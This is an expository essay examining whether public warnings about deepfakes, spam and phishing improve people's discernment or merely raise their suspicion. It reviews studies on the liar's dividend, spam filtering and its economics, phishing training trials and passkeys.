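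Researchers often measure discernment more simply, as the share of true items that people accept minus the share of false items they accept. In the example, this gap grows from 45 percentage points to 59 although sensitivity has not changed. If people became even more suspicious and accepted only half of the genuine messages, they would accept 5% of the frauds, and the gap would shrink back to 45 points. A wider gap may therefore reflect only a different threshold.

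### What warnings change

People are already fairly good at telling true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental papers covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They also made slightly more mistakes about true news than about false news, by 0.32 standard deviations. Pfänder and Altay concluded that there is more room to raise acceptance of true news than to lower acceptance of false news. But the false stories were ones that fact-checkers had already picked out, and subtler falsehoods may be harder to catch.

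A general warning can make people more doubtful. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran two online experiments on Americans. For the first, with 1,396 participants, they filmed an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and they made a deepfake of the same speech. Each participant saw one version, and half also saw a notice above it warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said.

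Participants then rated how far they agreed that the video was fake, on a seven-point scale. The warning raised agreement by 0.5 points (0.3 standard deviations) among those who watched the deepfake and by 0.73 points (0.5 standard deviations) among those who watched the real video. The difference between these effects could be due to chance, so there is no clear evidence that the warning made participants worse at telling the two videos apart. It did not make them better either, and participants who received no warning could not tell the videos apart. The warning's effect was therefore close to a pure rise in the threshold for accepting a video as real.

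The second experiment used a real clip from a 2002 debate in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, said he would protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for his party. Ternovski and colleagues showed the clip to 1,925 people who knew that Romney was a Republican. The warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24% to 35%, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on the full scale. It also made people 14 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that Romney had ever supported access to abortion.

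In both experiments the warning appeared directly above the video, and participants answered within minutes. People who read an article about deepfakes and watch a politician a week later may react less than the participants did. Reading such articles every week may strengthen the reaction, but the experiments did not test repeated exposure.

Misplaced doubt has already hurt someone outside the laboratory. Ternovski and colleagues recount that police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping, supposedly to get them thrown off the squad. Forensic experts later found no sign that anyone had manipulated the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

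Other kinds of public education can have a similar side effect. In autumn 2022 researchers ran an experiment with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. They showed most participants mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, advice on recognising false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation, and tested two versions of each kind of post. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

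In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in the invented statements, by 0.14 to 0.37 points, and four of the six also lowered belief in the true ones, by 0.10 to 0.13 points. The results were worse in Poland, where only the two fact-checking versions lowered belief in the invented statements, while four of the six lowered belief in the true ones. Hong Kong participants showed no clear change, perhaps because the sample was younger.

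The fact-checks did best because, in the United States, they widened the gap between belief in true statements and belief in invented ones. As the worked example shows, though, a change in threshold can widen that gap without increasing sensitivity. The effects on both kinds of statement had disappeared when the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later, so a single message does little lasting damage and gives little lasting protection.

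A small loss of trust in true news can outweigh a large fall in belief in false news, because people see much more true news. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, simulated a score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Measures that raised trust in reliable sources could change the score much more than measures against misinformation, which had little room to improve it.

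Fabricated news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet and news of every kind made up about 14%, according to a 2020 paper cited in a Pulitzer Center article. At those rates, roughly ten in every 1,000 news items would be fabricated. A campaign that stopped everyone from believing any fabricated item would prevent at most about ten mistakes per 1,000 items, and a fall of about one percentage point in the acceptance of true news would cancel that benefit.

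That calculation counts every mistake equally, which is often wrong, because believing in a false cancer cure can kill someone and doubting a true report about a football transfer does no harm. The figure also depends on a narrow definition of misinformation. Experts disagree about the definition, and misinformation is more common if it includes misleading stories as well as invented ones. The simulation is therefore a good argument against spreading general alarm about the news, but a weak one against warning people about a particular dangerous falsehood.

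### Whether training can do better

Psychologists have tried to teach discernment directly. Inoculation, also called prebunking, shows people weakened examples of manipulation so they can recognise the techniques later. Some versions use short videos and others use games, the best known being Bad News. Early studies reported that players became better at rejecting false posts.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then re-analysed five such experiments with signal detection methods. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports that they found the game had changed players' thresholds rather than their sensitivity. In the article's new data, players likewise gave lower ratings to both true and false posts and were little or no better at telling them apart. The article notes that players may have come to see the posts as less credible, or may merely have started to use the rating scale more strictly.

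Two larger analyses have since reached opposite conclusions. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos made people better at telling true from false without making them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people more suspicious overall but no better at telling true from false.

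The second analysis covered a wider range of methods, including an exercise in which participants wrote letters to older people. This may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because both analyses included inoculation. In mid-2025, Pfänder and Altay were preparing a third analysis from the original data. They thought it was not yet clear whether such training improves people's judgement or just makes them more sceptical. Anyone relying on public education as a defence against AI deception therefore cannot yet assume that it improves judgement.

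Encouragingly, the less favourable analysis found that paying participants for correct answers improved their sensitivity without changing their threshold. They cannot have learned anything about false news from being paid, so they must already have had some ability that they were not bothering to use. People about to transfer their own savings may also take more care than people filling in a survey, unless the fraudster has rushed or frightened them.

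### Unanswered calls

An unfamiliar number on a phone screen looks much the same whether the caller is a fraudster, an automated sales system or a hospital. People have almost no evidence to tell these calls apart until they pick up, so they can only avoid more of the unwanted ones by answering fewer calls from strangers.

In a Pew Research Center survey from July 2020, about eight in ten American adults said they generally did not answer their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Years of automated sales and scam calls are the obvious explanation, although people also have other reasons to ignore strangers. Most of those who did not pick up said they would check a voicemail. Voicemails take little effort to check and help people tell wanted calls from unwanted ones, because they can hear who is calling before deciding whether to respond.

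The habit of ignoring unknown callers probably hampered contact tracing during the Covid pandemic. Health departments employed tracers to phone people who had been near an infected person and ask them to stay at home. The calls usually came from unfamiliar numbers, and a delay of a few days could make them useless. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that in the summer of 2020, tracers failed to reach about a quarter of contacts in one North Carolina county and nearly half in another. Some of those people had probably given up on unknown callers, while others were at work, had changed their number or did not want to hear that they should isolate. The figures do not separate these reasons, so the share of missed contacts due to robocalls is unknown.

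Distrust of unknown numbers can burden honest callers more than it burdens robocallers. If only one person in five picks up, an automatic dialler can ring five times as many numbers, but a nurse with a list of forty patients has to reach those forty. A high volume of robocalls may therefore continue even though hardly anyone trusts an unknown number.

Planned measures can give people the evidence they lack about who is calling. American regulators required large telephone companies to start authenticating callers' numbers in 2021, which makes it harder to display a false one. A clinic can also text patients in advance to say when it will call and from what number. These measures help people tell genuine calls from scams, whereas a public warning about scam calls mostly gives them another reason not to answer.

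### The liar's dividend

Doubt about recordings can also help the people they expose. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend in 2019. Once the public knows that convincing deepfakes exist, a guilty person can call authentic evidence fake and hope that enough people believe the denial.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as a matter of inference, in which people find a denial more credible the more common they think fabrication is. In an invented example, a voter believes that 1% of scandalous recordings are fakes, that everyone who appears in a fake denies it, and that half of the guilty deny genuine recordings. Out of 1,000 recordings, the voter expects 10 honest denials and 495 dishonest ones, so a denial leaves only a 2% chance that the recording is fake. If the voter believes that 20% of recordings are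 fakes, the voter expects 200 honest denials and 400 dishonest ones, and the chance rises to 33%. Publicity about deepfakes can therefore increase the dividend even if nobody makes another deepfake.

Politicians were using the tactic before deepfakes were common. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, dismissed images of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". The same year Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own derogatory remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. In Gabon the accusation was aimed at the government, which had released a video showing the president in good health. A claim that the video was a deepfake helped to provoke an attempted coup.

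These examples come from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), the first experimental test of the idea. It reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing, either by reading about it or, in two of the experiments, by watching a video. They then read an invented response from the politician. Some responses stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and others blamed political opponents for spreading lies. In most of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response.

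After written reports, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21, averaged over four experiments. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim of misinformation. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed. In a further experiment, a fact-check eliminated the gain.

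The claims mostly failed after videos. Schiff and colleagues found an effect in only one of four comparisons. That was in November 2022, shortly after the midterm elections, when the attack on opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. They suggest that heightened partisanship may explain this, or that more people had heard of deepfakes by then. The share who had not heard of them fell from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in this one. The wording may also have mattered, because a politician who calls a video a deepfake implies that somebody put effort into faking it.

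Two other results fit the theory poorly. The false claims did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, so a single lie of this kind does not seem to make people doubt the news in general. And in the one experiment that included a plain denial, claiming misinformation beat an apology by 0.10 standard deviations but beat the denial by only 0.06, which could easily be chance. Politicians have always been able to gain by lying, and these experiments did not test whether awareness of fakes increases the gain. Testing that would require varying people's awareness and measuring how well the same lie works.

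A more recent experiment found an effect with video. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring a speech. Participants imagined seeing the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology from the politician or a statement from the politician that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale, they rated the politician's leadership ability just over 4 after the deepfake claim and about 3 after the apology. The false claim also made them more inclined to think the video had been manipulated.

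However, the experiment compared the lie only with an apology, and apologizing for being drunk at work means admitting to it. Some of the difference must therefore come from the damage the confession did to the politician. The researchers' analysis supports this, since the belief that the video was manipulated accounted for only about a sixth of the total effect. They ran the study in early 2024 on viewers who mostly did not know the politicians, while many participants in the earlier American experiments had found the videos familiar. The result is good evidence that people do not automatically believe what they see on video, but weaker evidence of how large the dividend is.

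Who benefits from public distrust depends largely on partisan loyalty. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) add a third factor to sensitivity and the general threshold, the tendency to accept claims more readily when they agree with one's own views. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) similarly reports that participants often mistook authentic video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Knowing that deepfakes exist gives such viewers a respectable reason to reject what they would rather not believe. In January 2021, some supporters of Donald Trump suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although Trump had posted it himself.

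A false denial can have procedural value in court even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) describes a commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and replies that somebody cloned his voice. The prosecution may need a forensic laboratory to refute a claim he can make in one sentence.

A camera could attach a digital signature to a recording to show where it came from and that nobody has altered it, which would give judges and viewers better evidence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that once most authentic recordings carry signatures, the liar's dividend disappears for signed recordings but grows for unsigned ones. A witness who filmed a massacre on an old phone would then find it harder than before to convince a court.

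## Spam and phishing: the same channel, different outcomes

Spam and phishing arrive in the same inboxes, and the public has known about both for more than twenty years. Spam has become a nuisance that most people can live with, but suspicion has not been enough to defeat phishing, which still leads to some of the most expensive frauds that Americans report.

### How spam became bearable

In the early 2000s some observers expected spam to drive people away from email. For *Spam 2007* (2007), Pew Research Center asked 1,405 American email users by phone in February and March 2007 how they felt about spam, and compared their answers with those from its surveys over the previous four years.

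| Share of users who said that | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam had increased in their personal account | – | 24% | 28% | 37% |
| spam was a big problem for them | 25% | – | – | 18% |
| spam made email or being online unpleasant | 71% | 77% | 67% | 63% |
| they used filters from their provider or employer | – | – | 65% | 71% |
| spam made them trust email less | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
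| spam made them use email less | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
| they had ordered something from a spam message | 7% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

More people noticed spam increasing, but fewer were bothered by it. Pew attributed this partly to a decline in pornographic spam, the kind that upset people most. The share of users who said they had received any fell from 71% in 2004 to 52% in 2007. People had also become better at dealing with spam, mainly by using filters.

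The surveys measure what people noticed, which is a rough guide to how much spam there was. The wording of several questions also changed slightly between years, and Pew Research Center reported a response rate of only 29% for 2007. But the drop in annoyance appears in several questions, so it is probably real.

Users learned to distrust email because of spam, and that distrust lasted even as the annoyance behind it was easing. In 2007, more than half still said spam had made them less trusting of email, about the same as in 2003. Spam also affected honest senders, since about one user in five said they used email less because of it.

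It is harder to say whether people became more discerning. The share who had clicked on a link in a spam message to find out more fell from 33% in 2003 to 23% in 2007, which Pew took as a sign of smarter behaviour. But the question asked whether people had ever done this, so anyone who had clicked by 2003 would still count in 2007. The fall must come from new users who had not clicked, old users who had forgotten, or chance differences between the samples. In 2003, 63% of users already said they knew spam as soon as they saw it, and 93% had never bought anything from it. Because the public was already wary when its complaints were near their height, growing wariness can explain only a small part of the relief.

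### How a filter learns

An email provider can judge a message by its source and by its content. If a computer has recently sent thousands of unwanted messages, the provider can refuse the next one without reading it. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues describe in *Click Trajectories* how blocklists of such computers pushed spammers into using botnets, networks of hijacked computers, so that the messages came from many ordinary machines.

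To judge content, a simple filter starts with the odds that any incoming message is spam. For each word in the message, it multiplies those odds by a ratio:

share of spam that contains the word ÷ share of genuine mail that contains the word

Suppose half of incoming mail is spam, so the odds start at 1 to 1. If "replica" appears in 2% of spam and 0.02% of genuine mail, its ratio is 100. If "watches" appears in 2.5% of spam and 0.25% of genuine mail, its ratio is 10. A message with both words has odds of 1,000 to 1 of being spam, and a filter that blocks anything above 100 to 1 will stop it. Now suppose the message comes from a trademark lawyer writing to a colleague, and it also names a case that they are working on. If that name is 50 times as common in the colleague's genuine mail as in spam, the odds fall to 20 to 1 and the message gets through. (The multiplication assumes that words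 occur independently. They don't, but the method works well enough to be useful.)

The ratios come from examples, many of which users supply by reporting messages as spam. Reports from some of a provider's customers therefore help protect the rest. If a spammer sends the same advertisement to five million customers, and the first 10,000 copies produce enough reports for the provider to recognise it, the provider can block the other 4,990,000. This protects even people who opened their first email account that morning. Suspicion spreads much more slowly, because each person has to learn it separately.

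A filter with a strict threshold, like a wary reader, loses some genuine mail. But the filter uses information that a reader doesn't have, such as the sender's history and the thousands of identical copies in other inboxes, so it can catch more spam without rejecting more genuine messages. Filters still lose some genuine messages, and the loss is easy to overlook. Pew found that 46% of email users almost never checked their spam folder, so they would not have known if a genuine message had landed there.

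Spammers are still active, and the security company Kaspersky classed about 47% of email sent worldwide in 2024 as spam. By April 2025, researchers from Columbia University and the security company Barracuda estimated that AI had written about half of the spam in Barracuda's collection. AI can word every copy differently, which makes the text harder to match to known spam, but email providers can still check the computer that sent the message and any website the message links to.

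### What a spammer needs to earn

A filter can also make spam unprofitable. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) uses a price range of $20 to $50 for sending a million emails. Most spammers advertise other people's shops for a commission, which Levchenko and colleagues put at 30% to 50% of each sale. If a typical order is $100, the spammer earns about $40 from it.

The number of sales a spammer needs from every million emails that reach an inbox is

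c ÷ [m × (1 − b)]

where c is the cost of sending a million emails, m is the commission on a sale, and b is the share of emails that filters block.

| Share blocked | Cost of reaching a million inboxes | Sales needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 to $50 | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| 90% | $200 to $500 | 5 to 12.5 |
| 99% | $2,000 to $5,000 | 50 to 125 |
| 99.9% | $20,000 to $50,000 | 500 to 1,250 |

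Without filters, a spammer can profit from roughly one buyer per million recipients. If a filter blocks 99% of the emails, the spammer needs about a hundred times that rate among the people the emails still reach. A small improvement to an already good filter can therefore raise the spammer's costs a lot. Going from 99% to 99.9% blocks less than one more email in every hundred sent, but it multiplies the cost of each delivered email by ten.

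Real campaigns have sold very little for the number of emails they sent. Schneier's blog post *The Economics of Spam*, which shares its title with Rao and Reiley's article, quotes researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet and watched it advertise a pharmacy. In 26 days, almost 350 million emails produced 28 sales worth $2,731.88. A spammer paying $20 to $50 per million emails would have spent $7,000 to $17,500 and lost money. The campaign's operators presumably had cheaper access to the botnet. The researchers were watching only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have brought in around $7,000 a day.

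These figures also show why suspicion alone could not have ended spam. Only one email in 12.5 million led to a sale, so almost everybody was already ignoring the offer. To match a filter that blocks 99% of spam, a public warning would have to deter 99 of every 100 remaining buyers. Those are the people least likely to listen, and some of them want the goods. Levchenko and colleagues received many of the pills and imitation watches they ordered from spam-advertised sites.

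Spam also continued to do harm. Rao and Reiley estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the $200 million or so that spammers and the shops they advertised took in worldwide. People stopped noticing most spam because firms kept paying for technology that hid it, and Rao and Reiley add that the cost would have been much higher without that investment.

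### Cutting off the payments

A shop that advertises by spam needs a bank to accept card payments. Levchenko and colleagues gathered nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced the sites behind them, which sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders and, where they could, followed the payment to the seller's bank. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

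Sellers could easily replace most parts of the business other than the bank. A new web address cost less than a dollar, and millions of hijacked computers could host a site. Replacing a bank was harder because few banks would knowingly take such customers, and opening an account took days or weeks. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse to settle certain kinds of payment with the banks involved. A few test purchases would update the list of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones.

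Around November 2011, a large software company tried something similar and began complaining to the card networks about accounts that were taking payments for pirated copies of its programs. The researchers were still buying from spam-advertised shops, and had completed 429 orders by the summer of 2012, so they could see whether the accounts stayed in use. In nearly every case, an account stopped appearing within 30 days of a complaint.

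They recorded what happened to 48 accounts that disappeared after complaints. In 33 cases the seller's next successful sale went through a different bank, in 5 it went through the same bank, and in 10 there were no more successful sales. When accounts disappeared without a complaint, sellers stayed with the same bank more than a third of the time. The complaints hurt software pirates most because the company pursued each new account as it opened. People in the trade wrote on Russian-language forums that the sales networks for pirated software had all closed.

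The medicine sellers found ways around the pressure. Some replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones so that the brand's owner would have no grounds for complaint. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, or asked new customers for identity documents to keep investigators out. Asking for documents was expensive, and one marketer reported that only about 10% of orders were going through. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how payment companies that served counterfeiters later shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

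The software company chose which sellers to pursue, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. It also tracks bank accounts rather than the number of spam emails people received. But it is good evidence that a few organisations can make a trade much less profitable without the public changing its behaviour.

### Has the harm from phishing faded?

Pew also asked email users about phishing. In 2005, 35% said they had received an unsolicited email asking for personal financial information, and in 2007, 36% did. For more recent years, the main American evidence is the complaints that victims send to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) includes figures for business email compromise, in which someone takes over or imitates a business account and persuades the victim to send money to the wrong place. This fraud often begins with phishing.

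| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing, complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing and spoofing, losses | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Business email compromise, complaints | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise, losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
| All internet crime, losses | $12.5 billion | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion |

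Complaints about phishing fell by 36% in two years, but reported losses grew more than elevenfold, and the average loss per complaint rose from about $63 to about $1,127. The fall in complaints alone therefore does not show that people have adapted. Perhaps people no longer report phishing emails that they recognise and delete, so a larger share of complaints now comes from people who lost money. Attackers may also have moved on to richer victims. We cannot tell from the totals which explanation is right. Losses from business email compromise have barely changed, which is better than growth but does not mean the harm is fading.

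Complaint data have other weaknesses. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent transfer may count as business email compromise, and one that leads to stolen records may count as a data breach. The phishing category also covers texts and phone calls. An unknown number of victims never report the crime, as CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes. Publicity can also increase complaints even when crime is steady. The figures also don't show how many attempts failed.

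The $216 million in losses in the "phishing" row probably misses most of the damage that phishing does. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) cites an estimate by the US government's cybersecurity agency that more than 90% of successful cyberattacks start with phishing. Even if the true share is well below that, the row leaves out a great deal. The total therefore probably understates the harm, although the elevenfold rise may exaggerate the trend. Neither figure supports the idea that public suspicion has made phishing a minor problem.

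### Training people to notice

Many employers try to teach their staff to be suspicious of email by sending them imitation phishing messages and showing a short lesson to anyone who clicks. This method, known as embedded training, is based on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake.

In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) tested the method at a company with more than 56,000 employees. From July 2019 to October 2020, 14,773 of them received imitation phishing emails during their normal work. Some emails linked to a fake website and others carried a dangerous attachment. The researchers counted how many people clicked, typed in a password or enabled the attachment's hidden commands. Employees who made a more serious mistake saw a page that explained the clues they had missed, with a video and quizzes, but they did not have to finish it.

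The training made employees more likely to fall for later messages, possibly because the page gave them a false sense that the company's IT department was protecting them. The researchers also found that a significant fraction of employees would eventually fall for phishing if the messages kept coming.

A larger trial was only slightly more encouraging. In 2025, Grant Ho and colleagues reported a randomised experiment in which more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital group in California, received ten imitation phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees fell for the fake emails 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it, which may be the main reason the training helped so little.

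Other studies have found that training helps. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes the findings on embedded training as contradictory and notes that several organisations have "repeat clickers" whom no form of training seems to help. Compulsory or better-designed lessons might work better than the ones in these trials. But both trials tested training roughly as companies use it, on staff doing their usual work, and the results give employers little reason to rely on it.

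Two other measures did better in the trial by Lain and colleagues. The first was a warning above suspicious emails, which reduced the number of people who fell for them. Longer warnings that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better than short ones. Such warnings are more useful than general advice to be careful, because they appear only on messages that a filter has flagged. But the researchers put the warnings on imitation phishing emails, so the trial does not show how much genuine mail employees would ignore if a filter flagged it by mistake.

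The second was a button for reporting suspicious email. Employees used it to report thousands of messages, revealing hundreds of real phishing campaigns new to the company. They reported the imitation emails so quickly that the company could have detected a new campaign within minutes of its launch. Such a button gives a company the kind of shared learning that made spam filters work. Unlike training, which has to make nearly everyone alert, it needs only a few alert people, provided that somebody acts on their reports.

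### Logging in without a password

Much phishing works because people can give away their passwords. The victim types the password into a false page, and the attacker then types it into the real one. Many companies add a second step, such as a six-digit code sent to the employee's phone, but the attacker can use the false page to collect the code as well and enter it before it expires.

A passkey lets someone log in to a website without sending it a secret. When someone creates a passkey, their phone or computer generates two linked numbers, called keys. The website stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user's device or password manager. To log the user in, the website sends a random number. The device signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. A security key is a small device that does the same job.

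The device protects against phishing because the browser sends it the address of the website requesting the login, and the device uses each key only for the website it was made for. Suppose an employee believes that "examp1e.com", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, is the company's real login page. The device has no key for that address, so the login fails however convincing the page is, and the employee has no password to type in instead.

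Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring security keys in early 2017. This is the company's own report, without a comparison group, and Google has unusually strong security in other ways. But the way security keys work gives good reason to believe the result, and their protection does not depend on how well people are paying attention.

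Passkeys protect logins and little else. If a website still accepts a password as a fallback, an attacker can ask the user for it. The attacker may also persuade a help desk to reset an account, or infect a computer that is already logged in. Someone who receives a false invoice from a supplier's hijacked account can pay it without giving away any login details.

### Cloned voices and faked meetings

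People who receive a strange request for money are often told to check it by speaking to the person who supposedly sent it. Voice cloning and deepfake video make that check less reliable. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call on which the firm's finance chief and all the other colleagues were deepfakes, set the doubts aside and transferred about $25 million. The employee had suspected fraud in time to avoid the loss, but relied on evidence that the criminals could forge.

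The FBI now counts complaints that mention AI. In 2025 it received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment frauds accounted for $632 million of that. In many of them, criminals use AI to hold thousands of conversations at once or to produce videos of celebrities recommending a scheme. Victims also lost more than $5 million to "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative who urgently needs help. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, older adults bore $352 million of the AI-related losses.

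Business email compromise, one of the frauds closest to phishing, drew 24,768 complaints, of which only 135 mentioned AI. Those 135 accounted for about 1% of the losses. But these counts depend on what victims report, and a victim usually cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote an email. Some people may also blame AI for a fraud that involved none. The figures are therefore a better measure of where victims notice AI than of how much criminals use it.

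The clues that give a fake away are also likely to disappear. The FBI describes false job applicants whose lips do not match their speech, or who cough on camera without the sound of a cough. Staff who learn to look for these faults will be poorly prepared for software that no longer makes them. Rules about payments last longer because they work however convincing the fake is. For example, a company can require an accountant to call a supplier on a number already in its records before changing the supplier's bank details. It can also require two people to approve every large transfer separately, with neither allowed to waive the rule because a senior colleague is in a hurry.

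When those checks fail, banks can sometimes still recover the money. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to steal. In one case, an older person buying a property in Missouri followed false instructions and sent more than $1.3 million. The FBI had the receiving account frozen. A month later a city government office in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank recalled the money, so one victim's report protected another, as happens with spam. But recovery depends on victims noticing quickly, and the amount saved was small compared with the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year.

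### Many buyers or one victim

A spammer who earns $40 a sale needs a steady supply of buyers, so anything that removes half of the responses removes half of the income. A phisher who wants to get into a company may need only one employee. If each of n employees has the same chance p of being fooled, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them is fooled is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

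In a company of 200 people, each with a 5% chance of being fooled, an attacker is almost certain to fool at least one. If training lowers each person's chance by 1.7 points, as in the hospital trial, the attacker still succeeds more than 99% of the time. Even if training cut it to 0.5%, the attacker would have a 63% chance of success. The expected number of victims would fall from ten to one, and the same drop in responses to spam would eliminate most of the seller's income.

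A successful phishing email can also earn far more than a spam sale. The average reported loss to business email compromise in 2025 was about $123,000, as much as a spammer would earn from some 3,000 sales. A criminal who expects that much has reason to spend days studying one company. The email then goes to a single person, so a filter has no earlier copies to recognise, and it mentions real projects and colleagues, so it looks like the genuine mail that a filter should let through. AI reduces the work of researching and writing such emails, so criminals can target smaller companies and ordinary households that were not previously worth the effort.

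Some phishing is closer to spam. A criminal who sends the same fake bank notice to millions of people, to collect card details worth a few dollars each, needs many victims, so filters can make the scheme unprofitable. An organisation gains more against targeted phishing by limiting the damage one mistake can do. An employee with no password to reveal and no power to send a large payment alone can be fooled without the company losing anything.

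## Altered photographs and deepfakes: does doubt protect people?

People who expect society to cope with deepfakes often point to Photoshop, the photo-editing program that Adobe released in 1990. That year, *Newsweek* warned that governments with something to hide would soon have no reason to worry about photographers. Jeffrey Westling, a policy associate at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argued in *Deep Fakes* in January 2019 that the warning had proved wrong because the public adapted. Clumsy and notorious fakes taught people what the software could do, and people began to judge a picture partly by who had published it. He expected them to adapt to faked video in the same way, without much help from legislators.

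One of his examples is *Time*'s June 1994 cover, a heavily darkened police photograph of O.J. Simpson. *Newsweek* printed the unaltered picture, so shoppers could see the two side by side, and the public was furious. In 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* quickly fired a journalist who had altered photographs from the Iraq War.

These examples fit two explanations. People may have become better at recognising altered pictures, which should protect them wherever they see one. Or newspapers may have become stricter about what they printed, which protects people only where an editor checks pictures before publication. Westling relied on both explanations and wrote that society had adapted "on its own". But an editor who fires someone for faking a picture is enforcing a rule, which is closer to planned adaptation. Westling also conceded that making a deepfake takes only a smartphone and that pictures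 spread much faster than in the 1990s.

### Who vouches for a photograph

*Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, by the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), gives the precedent a firmer basis. It responds to the philosopher Regina Rini, who had argued that a video lets people see an event for themselves without trusting anyone. In her view, recordings therefore discourage other sources from lying. For example, a politician who may be on tape has a reason not to lie about what was said. Rini feared that deepfakes would end this, because viewers would have to trust whoever made the video.

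Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were relying on other people all along. Someone who looks at a news photograph depends on photographers, editors and publishers following rules, and on colleagues punishing those who break them, just as someone who reads a thermometer depends on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it. People broke the rules for video before deepfakes, for instance by cutting a speech misleadingly or passing off old footage as new. On this view, deceptive deepfakes make recordings less reliable but not worthless.

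His history of faked photographs starts long before Photoshop. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold portraits of sitters with "spirits", a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Two years later, the Paris photographer Eugène Appert put the heads of revolutionaries on actors' bodies and sold the atrocity scenes as genuine. American newspapers routinely retouched and staged pictures between the 1880s and the 1920s. Matters improved when news photographers, like reporters shortly before them, built a professional identity around accuracy and made "faker" an insult.

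This adaptation succeeded, but it took decades and happened inside a profession. A news photographer who fakes a picture can lose a career, while someone who posts one anonymously can lose only the account. Habgood-Coote himself sees reasons for pessimism about how well societies enforce such rules, and he argues that the main victims of past failures were racial minorities. He also took some comfort from how bad most deepfakes were at the time and how much skill and computing a good one required, but deepfakes have since improved and become easier to make.

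### Can people spot a fake?

By 2017 the public had lived with Photoshop for 27 years. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, Nightingale, Wade and Watson (2017) showed 707 people five original photographs and five altered ones each. The researchers had smoothed skin, added or removed objects, bent buildings, changed shadows, or done all of these at once. Participants classified 66% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 72% of the originals and 60% of the altered pictures, and often could not say where an alteration was. They knew they were looking for fakes and typically spent half a minute on each picture, so people scrolling through a news feed probably do worse.

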